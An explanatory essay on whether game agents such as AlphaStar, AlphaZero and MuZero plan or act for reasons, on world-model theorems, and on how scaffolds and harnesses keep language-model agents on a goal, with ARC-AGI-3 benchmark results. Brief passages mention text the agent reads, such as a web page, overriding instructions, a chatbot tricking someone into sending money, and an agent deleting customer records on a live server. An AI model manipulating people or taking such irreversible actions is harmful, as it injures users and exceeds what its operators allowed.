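After AlphaStar has learned to imitate human players, reinforcement learning adjusts it using wins and losses. A value network estimates the result from each situation, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. If the estimate was 0.2 and AlphaStar wins, the result is 0.8 better than expected, and training makes the preceding actions more probable. If it loses, the difference is −1.2, and training makes them less probable. During training, the value network also receives information about what the opponent is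 doing, which AlphaStar can't use to choose its actions. This information makes the estimates much more accurate, and in one of Vinyals and colleagues' experiments it raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%. After training, AlphaStar plays without the value network.

In StarCraft, trial and error can lead an agent to abandon a strategy too early. An agent that fights well with ground units will lose more often when it first tries to build aircraft, so it will stop trying long before it learns to use them well. AlphaStar received extra reward for following a summary of a human strategy, which included the player's first 20 buildings and units in order. This reward kept it practising strategies that it might otherwise have abandoned.

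Self-play also has a weakness in this game because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these strategies indefinitely. In a simplified experiment, agents trained by plain self-play earned a high rating of 1,519, but on average they won only 46% of their games against the past version they did worst against. Including games against earlier versions in training raised this to 71%.

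The full system used a league of 12 learning agents, which regularly added frozen copies of themselves until it contained almost 900 players. It had three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** play themselves and past members of the league, with more games against opponents that beat them often.
- **Main exploiters** play only the current main agents and look for weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

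If a main agent beats three past players in 90%, 50% and 20% of their games, one simple version of the rule would make them its opponents in about 7%, 36% and 57% of its next games. This pushes the agent to learn to beat every player, whereas training on its average result would let it stay weak against a rare but very effective strategy. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824 in the simplified experiments.

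All three kinds of agent start by imitating human play and are rewarded for winning. Yet an exploiter can become a specialist that beats the main agent and loses to many others. "Trained to win" is therefore an incomplete description of an agent's objective, which also depends heavily on which opponents it has to beat.

After 44 days of training, Vinyals and colleagues entered AlphaStar's main agents in the game's official online system under anonymous accounts. The agents reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races (playable factions), all at Grandmaster level. Versions trained only to imitate people averaged 3,699. The main agents won 61 of their last 90 games against opponents picked by the matchmaking system.

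AlphaStar does not use any value during play that an engineer could reverse to make it play to lose. A strategy summary can specify particular buildings but not defeat. Making every unlikely action likely would cause AlphaStar to lose, but only by making it incompetent. To make it play to lose, the engineer would have to retrain it with the reward reversed. Even then, the penalty for departing from human play would hinder this training, because the people in the recordings were trying to win.

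### Do these systems act for reasons?

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. On this view, those that use a model to search ahead can do something more, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

Dung sets out the argument, which has roughly three steps, before criticising it. First, a system of this sort represents which states its actions are likely to lead to and how valuable those states are. Second, given the system's goal, the fact that an action leads to a valuable state counts in favour of that action. Third, the system uses its representations of such facts to choose, so it acts on the basis of facts that favour its actions, which is what acting for a reason is.

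AlphaZero seems to act for reasons. If pushing a pawn to d5 leads to better positions than pushing one to c6, that is a reason to play d5, and AlphaZero finds it through search and acts on it. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* distinguishes the reasons why something happens from the reasons for which someone acts, which helps show why this description is more than a figure of speech. Someone who misses a lecture because they overslept has a reason why they missed it, but they didn't miss it for that reason. Someone who goes to the doctor because they keep oversleeping does act for that reason. A falling stone has only reasons why it falls. The merits of AlphaZero's move are part of the process that selects it, which is at least closer to the visit to the doctor.

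Dung objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control. AlphaZero already counts as goal-directed because of this ability, so saying that it also "acts for reasons" would count the same ability twice. Philosophers usually also require that the reasons belong to the agent as a whole. The human brain calculates the consequences of possible arm movements, but the person cannot notice or reflect on these calculations. Dung argues that if weighing outcomes were enough, these calculations might count as intentional action too.

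Part of the disagreement is about what reasons are. Alvarez (2016), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, defends the view that all reasons are facts, not mental states. Butlin's argument is easiest to accept on this view, since the strength of d5 is a fact regardless of what goes on in the machine. Dung assumes that reasons either are mental states or need mental states to represent them, so a machine that acts for reasons must also have something like beliefs. Even if reasons are facts, that doesn't settle whether Butlin is right, because not everything that responds to a reason acts for it.

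Dung offers a set of sufficient conditions. To meet them, a system must have informational states that are separate from its motivations and that it can combine with different motivations. These states must have some internal structure, and the system must revise them in light of new evidence. It must also be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them. Dung doesn't require consciousness, and leaves open whether simpler conditions would be enough.

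AlphaZero and MuZero meet different parts of this standard. AlphaZero's rules are entirely separate from its values, so one could pair the same rules with the aim of losing. But it can't revise those rules, so if knights began to move differently, its search would go on using the old ones. MuZero does better here because it learned its model from experience, though it stops learning when training ends. However, its information is less separate from its motivation than AlphaZero's. Its hidden states hold whatever helps to predict reward, value and good moves for one particular aim, so they may leave out details that matter only for losing.

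Neither system meets the condition about reflection. The search in the Stockfish game changed which move looked best, but it never evaluated whether winning was worth pursuing or whether a high value was a good reason to choose a move.

Dung is right that forward search with a model amounts to goal-directed control, but that doesn't refute Butlin. Butlin assumes from the start that agency comes in a range of forms and, as Dung acknowledges, grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding by intentional action. The two agree on what the machines do, so further detail about AlphaZero's search wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether a reason has to be one that the agent could recognise as its own.

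### The case of AlphaStar

Butlin's claim awkwardly implies that AlphaStar has no more than minimal agency, because it has no model and does no forward search. A much weaker learning program that searched a few moves ahead in a simple board game could qualify as acting for reasons, while AlphaStar would not, despite playing StarCraft at Grandmaster level. Butlin elsewhere ties goals to reinforcement learning as opposed to supervised learning, so AlphaStar's imitation of human players wouldn't have been enough by itself to give it goals.

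This claim is less absurd than it sounds, because it concerns how a system chooses its moves, not how well it plays. Still, suppose that AlphaStar sees enemy aircraft and builds defences against them. Given the aim of winning, the presence of the aircraft counts in favour of building the defences. AlphaStar's input represents this fact, and its action depends on it. But its design has no explicit representation of why the fact matters, such as a prediction that the aircraft will destroy its base if it doesn't build the defences. Whether AlphaStar acts for a reason depends on whether acting for a reason requires representing that connection too.

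Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, would say that planning isn't necessary. They compare systems without a model to fast, automatic human thinking, and systems with one to slow, deliberate thinking. People do many things on purpose without imagining alternatives, such as braking when a child runs into the road. The comparison is limited, because a driver can usually explain afterwards why they braked and can stop to think when the situation is unfamiliar, while AlphaStar has no slower method to fall back on.

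Butlin's claim might apply to AlphaStar if its network learned to compare outcomes internally, but only examining the trained network could show whether it did.

The more recent *Agency as a functional kind (2026)* would make the line sharper still. It proposes that one essential property explains what agents have in common, namely the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. These are models of what would happen if the agent did something, including things it never does. Nearly everything in AlphaZero's search tree is counterfactual in this sense, because AlphaZero plays only one of the moves it examines. MuZero fits even better because it makes its own model, whereas AlphaZero's engineers supplied the rules. AlphaStar has no such ability built in. Even in training, its value network judged only situations that actually arose.

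The definition is meant to be flexible and to cover both natural and artificial agents, but it fits goal-directedness poorly. A program that used the rules of chess to work out the consequences of every legal move, then picked a move at random, would have excellent counterfactual models of its actions but no tendency to win. AlphaStar has a very strong tendency to win, even though it has no such models built in.

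## How much planning depends on a simulator

AlphaZero can examine hundreds of moves that it never plays because its engineers gave it a simulator. A simulator is anything that returns the next situation for a proposed action without carrying the action out. The rules of chess, written as a program, are an exact simulator. MuZero's learned model is an approximate one, and AlphaStar plays without one. If a game agent's planning depends heavily on its simulator, the agent may not be able to plan outside the game, or even inside it if the goal changes.

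Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced nearly every use of the rules in AlphaZero's search with MuZero's learned model.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can query before acting | The exact rules, for any position | Its learned model, plus the legal moves in the actual position | Nothing |
| How often | 800 simulations per move in training, far more in matches | 800 simulations per move in board games, 50 in Atari | Never |
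| Whether it can take a move back | Yes, within the search | Yes, within the search | No |

Every simulation starts again from the current position, so a disastrous line of play wastes only computing time. None of the three can take back a move in the real game, but in training all three can lose and start another game.

### Removing the search

Silver and colleagues removed the search from a fully trained AlphaGo Zero and entered the bare network in a tournament of Go programs, where it played its most probable move each turn. It reached a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full system with five seconds per move. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Extrapolating the usual formula to the 2,130-point gap gives the bare network roughly one win in 200,000 games.

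Still, 3,055 is close to the 3,144 rating that AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, had with its search running. The bare network had also learned by copying the results of searches with 1,600 simulations each, so the experiment removed search from play but not from training.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these two contributions in MuZero. They used eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small 9×9 board, and three simulated bodies to control. They trained versions of MuZero that searched at some stages and not at others, then scored them on a scale from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for the full system.

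| Where the agent searches | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step ahead only, to compute training targets | 46.7% |
| Deeper, to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Deeper, to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| Deeper, for both of these | 90.3% |
| Deeper, for both of these and in the final test | 100% |

Deeper search during training added about 44 points, and search in the final test added about 10. The main exceptions were 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, where search in the test mattered a lot. Training didn't need very deep search, since looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

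These results make it harder to classify MuZero as goal-directed in the stronger sense, which requires an agent to choose by comparing outcomes. MuZero does compare outcomes before it acts, but in most of these tasks it would do nearly as well from its network alone if the comparison were removed after training. That is much closer to habitual control. Go is an exception, so people who take AlphaZero as their model of a game agent will probably overestimate how much other game agents plan.

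Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents the exact simulator in place of the learned model, and the median score rose by only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator also revealed information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. When the researchers replaced MuZero's usual search with one that examines every move in turn, scores collapsed, even with the exact simulator. The simulator returns the right next position, but the agent still has to estimate that position's value. Its estimates were apparently poor for moves that it would rarely make, and its usual search had kept it away from those moves.

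Planning also helped agents only a little in unfamiliar environments. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents to play a simplified Pac-Man on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then tested them on mazes of a different kind. Search with the exact simulator helped somewhat, mostly for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what training directly on the new mazes would achieve.

### Where MuZero's model is accurate

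In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. To examine the learned models, they compared the total reward each model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the reward the real environment gave.

The predictions were very accurate a step or two ahead but got worse the further ahead they went, even for the agent's own way of playing. They were also worse for unfamiliar behaviour. He et al. ranked every possible sequence of four actions (eight in the pole task) by how likely the agent was to choose it, and found larger errors for less likely sequences. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, the predictions of a model from early in training were also very inaccurate for the better policy that the same agent later learned. This limits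 what planning can discover, because a search can't find a good plan if the model scores it as bad.

In a further experiment, He and colleagues gave every action the same initial probability so that the search could explore freely. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model. This search failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It worked somewhat in the pole task, but far less well than with the exact simulator. The network's move probabilities in MuZero therefore not only save time but also keep the search among the actions for which the model is accurate.

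Schrittwieser and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in Go, where MuZero's learned model did as well as AlphaZero's exact rules even in ten-second searches, about a hundred times longer than those in training. I don't think the two findings conflict. The Go searches still followed the network's move probabilities, so they mostly stayed near the kind of play the model was trained on, and He and colleagues didn't test Go.

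### Giving the agent a new goal

Suppose an engineer wants a trained AlphaZero chess agent to get a knight to the corner square a1, whether or not it wins. The engineer can write a short program that checks the board for a knight on a1, and the agent's simulator, which applies the rules of chess, will still produce correct positions. The old network would be a poor guide to the new goal, so the agent would need retraining, but the simulator would not need to change.

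MuZero's simulator may be much less useful, because its predicted next states have no training target of their own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Researchers call a model value equivalent if it gives the right values for some chosen set of policies and value functions, even if it gets other things wrong. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training in these terms.

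In a simple example, a left-hand door leads to a red room, a right-hand door leads to a blue room, and each room holds one coin. An agent that collects coins can plan just as well with a model that treats the two rooms as the same. If the goal changes to standing in the blue room, the agent can't use that model to choose a door. As a model has to give correct values for a larger set of policies and value functions, fewer wrong models qualify, until only the true one is left. Training on one reward rules out far fewer wrong models.

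MuZero would therefore have two problems in getting a knight to a1. Its hidden state may not record the knight's position in a form the engineer could read. The task will also often require moves that a player trying to win would avoid, and the model is least accurate for those moves. The second problem is an inference from the results of He et al., who varied the policy and not the goal, but I think it's a fairly safe one. Training the model to reconstruct the screen as well could help with the missing information. Hamrick et al. tried this and got a slightly more accurate model, with no real change in how the agent behaved on its original task.

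AlphaStar has no simulator to reuse, so it would need retraining here too.

### The world-model theorem

An agent without a built-in model might still have learned one implicitly. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, the agent must have learned one.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The probability P(s′|s,a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent takes a goal as input and has a maximum failure rate δ, which means it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.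 If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the largest possible error at depth 101 is nearly 0.005, more than P itself, so the estimate could miss the event entirely.

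The proof infers the probabilities of events in the environment from the agent's choices. For example, a lock might open on some unknown fraction of attempts, and the agent can always shut it again. The agent's goal is to try the lock 100 times and get either "at most k openings" or "more than k openings", and its first move commits it to one of the two. A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely. If it picks "more than k" at k = 69 and switches to "at most k" at k = 70, the lock opens about 70% of the time. The agent never states that number, but its policy must contain the information for it to choose correctly for every k.

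Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. The extended theorem also requires agents to master fewer goals.

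The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a model only in the weak sense that an outsider could recover the information from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan.

### Does an agent with one goal escape?

The theorem doesn't cover an agent with a single goal, and Cifuentes gives an example that shows why. An agent can try to move left or right along a row of five positions. Each attempt may fail and leave it where it was, and left and right moves have separate success rates. Stepping off either end returns the agent to the middle. If its only goal is to reach the middle eventually, a policy of always heading there is certain to succeed, however often the moves fail. The policy therefore carries no information about the two rates.

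A harder goal reveals a little more about the environment. Suppose the agent has to reach either end and then return to the middle on the very next step. If it always goes in one direction, its chance of success is the success rate for that direction, so a perfect agent's choice shows which rate is higher, but not by how much. Richens and colleagues therefore say that fully determining the environment requires the best policies for multiple goals. They also prove that the environment can't be determined from the policies of agents concerned only with the result of their next action, even if those agents have many such goals.

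As far as the theorem goes, AlphaStar could reach Grandmaster level without a general model of StarCraft, though it may still have one. Beating skilled opponents is much more demanding than reaching the middle of a row, and a network might well learn a great deal about the game's dynamics in the process. Another reason chess fits the theorem badly is that captured pieces don't come back, so a player can't get from every position to every other unless starting a new game counts as a move.

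### Language models as simulators

A language-model agent comes closer to the theorem's conditions in one respect, because it accepts many different goals as input. If it could reliably complete many kinds of long tasks in some environment, its policy would have to contain a lot of information about what actions do there.

A language-model agent can also write down what it expects a command to do before running it, compare this with the expected result of another command, and choose between them. The model then serves as its own simulator. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work in which a language model predicted the next situation in this way. A language model has a big advantage over MuZero's model because its first stage of training isn't tied to a particular reward. It learns to predict text about many kinds of actions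 and consequences, including many that don't matter for winning a game. But its written predictions may be wrong, and the agent may find this out only by acting.

Lehrach and colleagues found that language models which pick moves directly in board and card games often make illegal moves and play without much foresight. So they had the language model write the game's rules as a Python program, and left the choice of moves to tree search. The method has four steps:

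1. The agent plays a few games at random and records them.
2. The language model reads the recordings and a description of the rules, then writes functions for the legal moves, the next state, the rewards and the end of the game.
3. The software tests these functions against every recorded move and sends any errors back to the language model, until the program passes all the tests or the budget runs out.
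4. Tree search uses the finished program to choose moves in real games.

Card games need one more function, because a player can't see the whole state. The language model writes code that guesses a history of the game consistent with what the player has seen, and the search works from those guesses. In the harder version of this task, the recordings never include the hidden cards, so the tests can check only whether a guessed history reproduces the player's own observations.

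This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of ten games. Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the ten so that no model could have read about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model at the time, and later models may look further ahead without help. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a similar result on a small scale, with experiments that cost about two dollars in total. In Connect Four, search using a world model written as code beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1.

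These programs are much better suited to a change of goal than MuZero's model is. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a standard set of functions for them, including one that returns the next state and another that returns each player's payoff. To make the agent play to lose, an engineer could reverse the payoffs and change only that and any code that estimates the value of unfinished games. The search can use the program without further training if its rules are correct.

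A program could pass every test in Lehrach and colleagues' method and still have a rule wrong. The tests come from random games, so they could miss an error that matters only in positions random players almost never reach. A search for strong moves may soon reach those positions. He and colleagues found a similar weakness in MuZero, but here a person can read the code and correct it.

### Irreversible actions

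The method for writing a game model starts with random play, which is harmless in Connect Four. But an agent that typed random commands into a company's live server to learn how it worked could delete customer records.

Software offers partial substitutes for a simulator. An agent repairing a program can work on a copy, run the tests, and restore the old version if they fail. This gives it something like a game agent's freedom to take moves back, but it has to actually carry out each attempt. The copy also doesn't include customers, and the agent can't unsend an email to them. For such actions it can only rely on its own prediction, and a mistake has real consequences.

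The world-model theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that the agent can return to any earlier state. Richens and colleagues think their limits would probably be even tighter in more realistic environments. They argue that an agent that can't feasibly learn how its environment works in advance has no guarantee of success at long tasks and will have to learn as it goes, no faster than the environment responds.

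### What the agent brings to its planning

AlphaZero's engineers gave it the rules and a search procedure, and it learned through training to evaluate positions and choose which moves to consider. The removal experiments suggest that neither the built-in parts nor the learned parts are very effective alone.

The supplied rules are the easiest part of the simulator to replace, since MuZero learned its own model of the game and played Go at least as well as AlphaZero. In that sense MuZero does more of its own planning than AlphaZero, even though its model is less accurate and probably less useful for any other goal. But MuZero could learn the model only because it could restart the game on demand and get a score for every attempt, and AlphaZero and AlphaStar also depended on this. I would therefore credit game agents with skill at planning within their games, but not with a general ability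 to plan.

Lehrach and colleagues' agent needs far less from the environment, because it can build a simulator for a new game from a written description and a few games of random play. Engineers still supply its search procedure, and the description specifies what counts as winning.

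## How a language model is given a goal in words

A language-model agent gets its goal at run time, as a sentence in its context. For this to work, the sentence has to influence what the model writes, and that influence has to last until the task is finished. Maintaining it depends heavily on the scaffold.

### How a sentence changes the probabilities

A language model uses the whole context to compute a score, z, for each token that could come next. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

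p(token) = e^z(token) / Σ e^z

The sum runs over all the tokens. A sentence at the start of the context can change the scores of every later token, and this is how a goal given in the prompt affects the output.

Suppose the context describes a chess position in which White's queen can give checkmate, retreat, or move to a square where Black will capture it. If each move were a single token and there were no other options, the model might compute these scores under two different instructions:

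| Move | Score if told to win | Probability | Score if told to lose | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate | 3.0 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Retreat | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Give up the queen | 0.0 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.74 |

Changing one word of the instruction reverses the model's play, but the model can only follow the instruction using abilities it already has. A model that had learned nothing about bad chess would probably be as clumsy at losing on purpose as AlphaZero's network is when an engineer reverses its value estimates.

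The instruction is only one part of the context. A web page the agent opens, or a long record of its own mistakes, changes the scores in the same way. Developers use post-training to make the model give special weight to instructions from users, but other text can sometimes override this learned tendency.

### The agent loop

A single call to a language model produces one piece of text, and the network keeps no memory of it afterwards. The scaffold gets sustained work out of the model by calling it repeatedly:

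1. **Assemble the context.** The scaffold combines the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. **Generate.** The model writes some text, often including reasoning about what to do next.
3. **Parse.** The scaffold looks for an action in the agreed format.
4. **Execute.** It carries out the action, for example by running a command.
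5. **Append.** It adds the result to the record.
6. **Check the stopping rule.** If the rule doesn't apply yet, the scaffold goes back to step 1.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a function that averages a list of numbers, because one of its tests fails. In the first round, the model writes a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs it and appends the output, which shows a division by zero when the list is empty. In the second round, the model opens the file. In the third, it writes a correction but leaves out a bracket in the tool request, so the scaffold can't parse it and appends an error message. In the fourth, the model resends the correction in the right format. In the fifth, it runs the tests, which pass, and in the sixth, it writes that the work is finished. The scaffold then runs the tests itself and ends the loop.

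The request to repair the function was in the context in all six rounds only because the scaffold put it there each time. Other parts of the scaffold also helped to keep the agent on its task:

| Part | Steps | What it contributes | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and request | 1, 2 | The goal is in the context whenever the model writes | Whatever the model can infer from the record |
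| Record and notes | 1, 5 | Later actions build on earlier ones | The goal, but every round starts from scratch |
| Plan file | 1, 5 | Sub-goals survive when the record gets too long | The overall goal, with sub-goals to work out again |
| Retries | 3, 4 | A failed action leads to another attempt | An agent that one slip can stop |
| Stopping rule | 6 | The loop continues until the work is done or the budget runs out | A single reply, or a loop with no end |

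Once the work is under way, a model that is good at continuing text can often carry on without the request, because the record of a half-finished repair makes it fairly obvious what someone was trying to do. The record is harder to replace, because without it the agent in the example would run the tests, find the division by zero, and then do the same in the next round.

The stopping rule can make an agent look more determined than the model is. If the scaffold stops as soon as the model claims success, the agent will sometimes give up early. If the scaffold checks the tests and sends the model back to work whenever they fail, the same model will persist for as long as the budget allows. Part of that persistence comes from a few lines of ordinary code. (Agents can also lose track of a goal over long runs, which is a question about its stability.)

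The goal lies partly in the trained network, not only in the scaffold. If the network's parameters were random, the same loop, prompt and plan file would produce gibberish. AlphaZero's search is also ordinary software that calls a network repeatedly. But AlphaGo Zero's network still played to win without its search, while a language model without a prompt has no particular task, only general tendencies from training, such as being helpful to whoever writes to it.

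### Playing the part of a goal-seeker

Some researchers doubt that a language model acting on a stated goal has that goal itself. Jacob Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that people wrote the training text in order to achieve things. A model that predicts such text well can benefit from working out what kind of author probably wrote it, including what that author believed and wanted. Andreas argues that models do infer such properties, at least roughly, and that the inferred goals then shape the text they generate. An idealised version of this process is

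p(next | context) = Σ p(author | context) × p(next | author, context)

where the sum runs over possible kinds of author. Suppose there are only two kinds of chess player, experts who find a certain checkmate 90% of the time and beginners who find it 30% of the time. If the prompt describes the player as a grandmaster, the model might give 90% weight to an expert. It then plays the checkmate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

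Suppose the record also contains three blunders of a kind that experts make 2% of the time and beginners 30% of the time. The weight on an expert falls to about 0.3%, and the probability of checkmate falls to 0.30. A pure imitator would therefore treat its own mistakes as evidence that it should play badly, even though the instruction to win is still there. Post-training probably weakens this effect by rewarding recovery from errors. Real networks also may not follow the formula exactly.

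*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbot behaviour as role play. The paper illustrates this with twenty questions, in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object and the user tries to guess it. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A person would choose an object at the start, whereas the chatbot apparently only acts like a player who has chosen one.

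A role that an agent reliably acts on has the same effects as a goal, and Shanahan and colleagues accept much of this objection. They note that if a chatbot with access to email tricks someone into sending money, it is little comfort to the victim that the chatbot was only playing a part. Similarly, the repaired averaging function from the earlier example works equally well whether the agent wanted to repair it or was playing a programmer who wanted to.

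The role-play reading is still useful where it predicts different behaviour. Someone who really wants to win at chess will keep trying after a few blunders, while a model playing the role of a chess player may switch to the role of a weaker player. Researchers can test how well an agent resists such cues, and the results bear directly on Dung's minimal definition, which requires a system to keep seeking its goal when disturbed.

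A scaffold can give an agent a commitment that the model alone lacks. If the chatbot in twenty questions writes its object in a notes file before the first question, and the scaffold includes that file in every later context, the chatbot will usually give the same answer each time someone regenerates it. The role-play reading therefore fits a bare model better than it fits an agent that keeps records of its plans.

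### Games without instructions

Most popular games appear in the training text, so a language model that plays one may be relying on what people wrote about it. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of new turn-based video games, each played on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells over several levels. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning, and the designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols that might give this away. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it.

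The system prompt for the models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." This input goal has almost no content, because the agent has to find out which situations count as a win. The agent's main evidence of a win is that the game moves on to the next level. In an earlier post on the preview version, ARC Prize used the term "goal acquisition" for the ability to set intermediate goals without knowing the ultimate one.

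AlphaZero did not have this problem because its engineers supplied the rule for scoring finished games. An agent that began with random moves, as AlphaZero did, would rarely get a reward in ARC-AGI-3, because the designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. But an agent can make some progress without understanding the goal. The winner of the 2025 preview competition was a small network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. It tried as many of those actions as it could, relying on chance to reach a win, and scored 12.58%.

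The scores measure efficiency as well as success. If a good human player needs h actions for a level and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, matching the human on the first three and failing the other two gives 40%.

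This makes low scores easy to misread. Completing only the first of five levels at human efficiency scores 6.7%, so an agent that did this in one of thirteen games and completed nothing else would average about 0.5%. The models also don't know how ARC Prize will score them. An agent that wins slowly may still be pursuing its stated goal, since nobody asked it to win in few moves.

ARC Prize keeps most of the games private and uses a set of 55 for its official tests of commercial models. At the launch in March 2026, the best score on that set was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two newer models scored lower, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5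 on ARC-AGI-3*.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same private set of games.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to decide what to carry forward in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests. When a conversation gets long, it applies compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version that the model can continue from.

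The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, so it helps to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort makes little difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

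OpenAI had already run a more detailed experiment on Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company describes two problems with the official harness of the time. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games.)

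With the new settings, Sol kept more of its history, along with its understanding of the game, including its best guess about what counts as winning. In the official harness, Sol had to form this guess again before every move, and OpenAI found that it struggled to follow a coherent strategy. The word "win" in the system prompt maintained only a very general goal, and Sol also had to remember what winning meant in that game.

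However, the experiment doesn't cleanly separate remembering the goal from other kinds of memory. An agent that forgets what a button does will also waste moves, even if it remembers its goal. OpenAI changed both settings together in its published comparison, and it has an interest in showing that the official score was too low.

It is also unclear which harness better shows what the model is really like. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the official harness tested Sol under conditions it wasn't trained for. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's results by saying that general settings available to all customers are fair, but harnesses built specifically for the benchmark are not. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and argues that a future general AI should also be able to solve the games with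 the Standard harness.

Purpose-built harnesses raise a concern because people can put their own knowledge of a game into the software. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% in one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% both times. These uneven results suggest that the Duke harness supplied strategies suited to some games, whereas keeping a model's own reasoning helps in games generally.

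Differences between more general harnesses can also be large. In *Continual Harness*, Karten compared two systems that used the same model and game interface and had no access to the rules. One scored 20.54% on the public set. The other scored 8.25% and cost about seven times as much. But more software isn't always better. In the 2026 competition, ARC Prize found that one prize-winning entry scored highest with all its extra software turned off.

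A model can also use notes to pass on what it has learned to another model. Agno, a company that makes agent software, reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that Google's small Gemini Flash model scored 37.33% by itself and 96.42% after receiving notes from GPT-5.6. These are the company's own figures, and the notes may have contained detailed solutions, in which case Gemini Flash could follow directions without working out the aim of each game.

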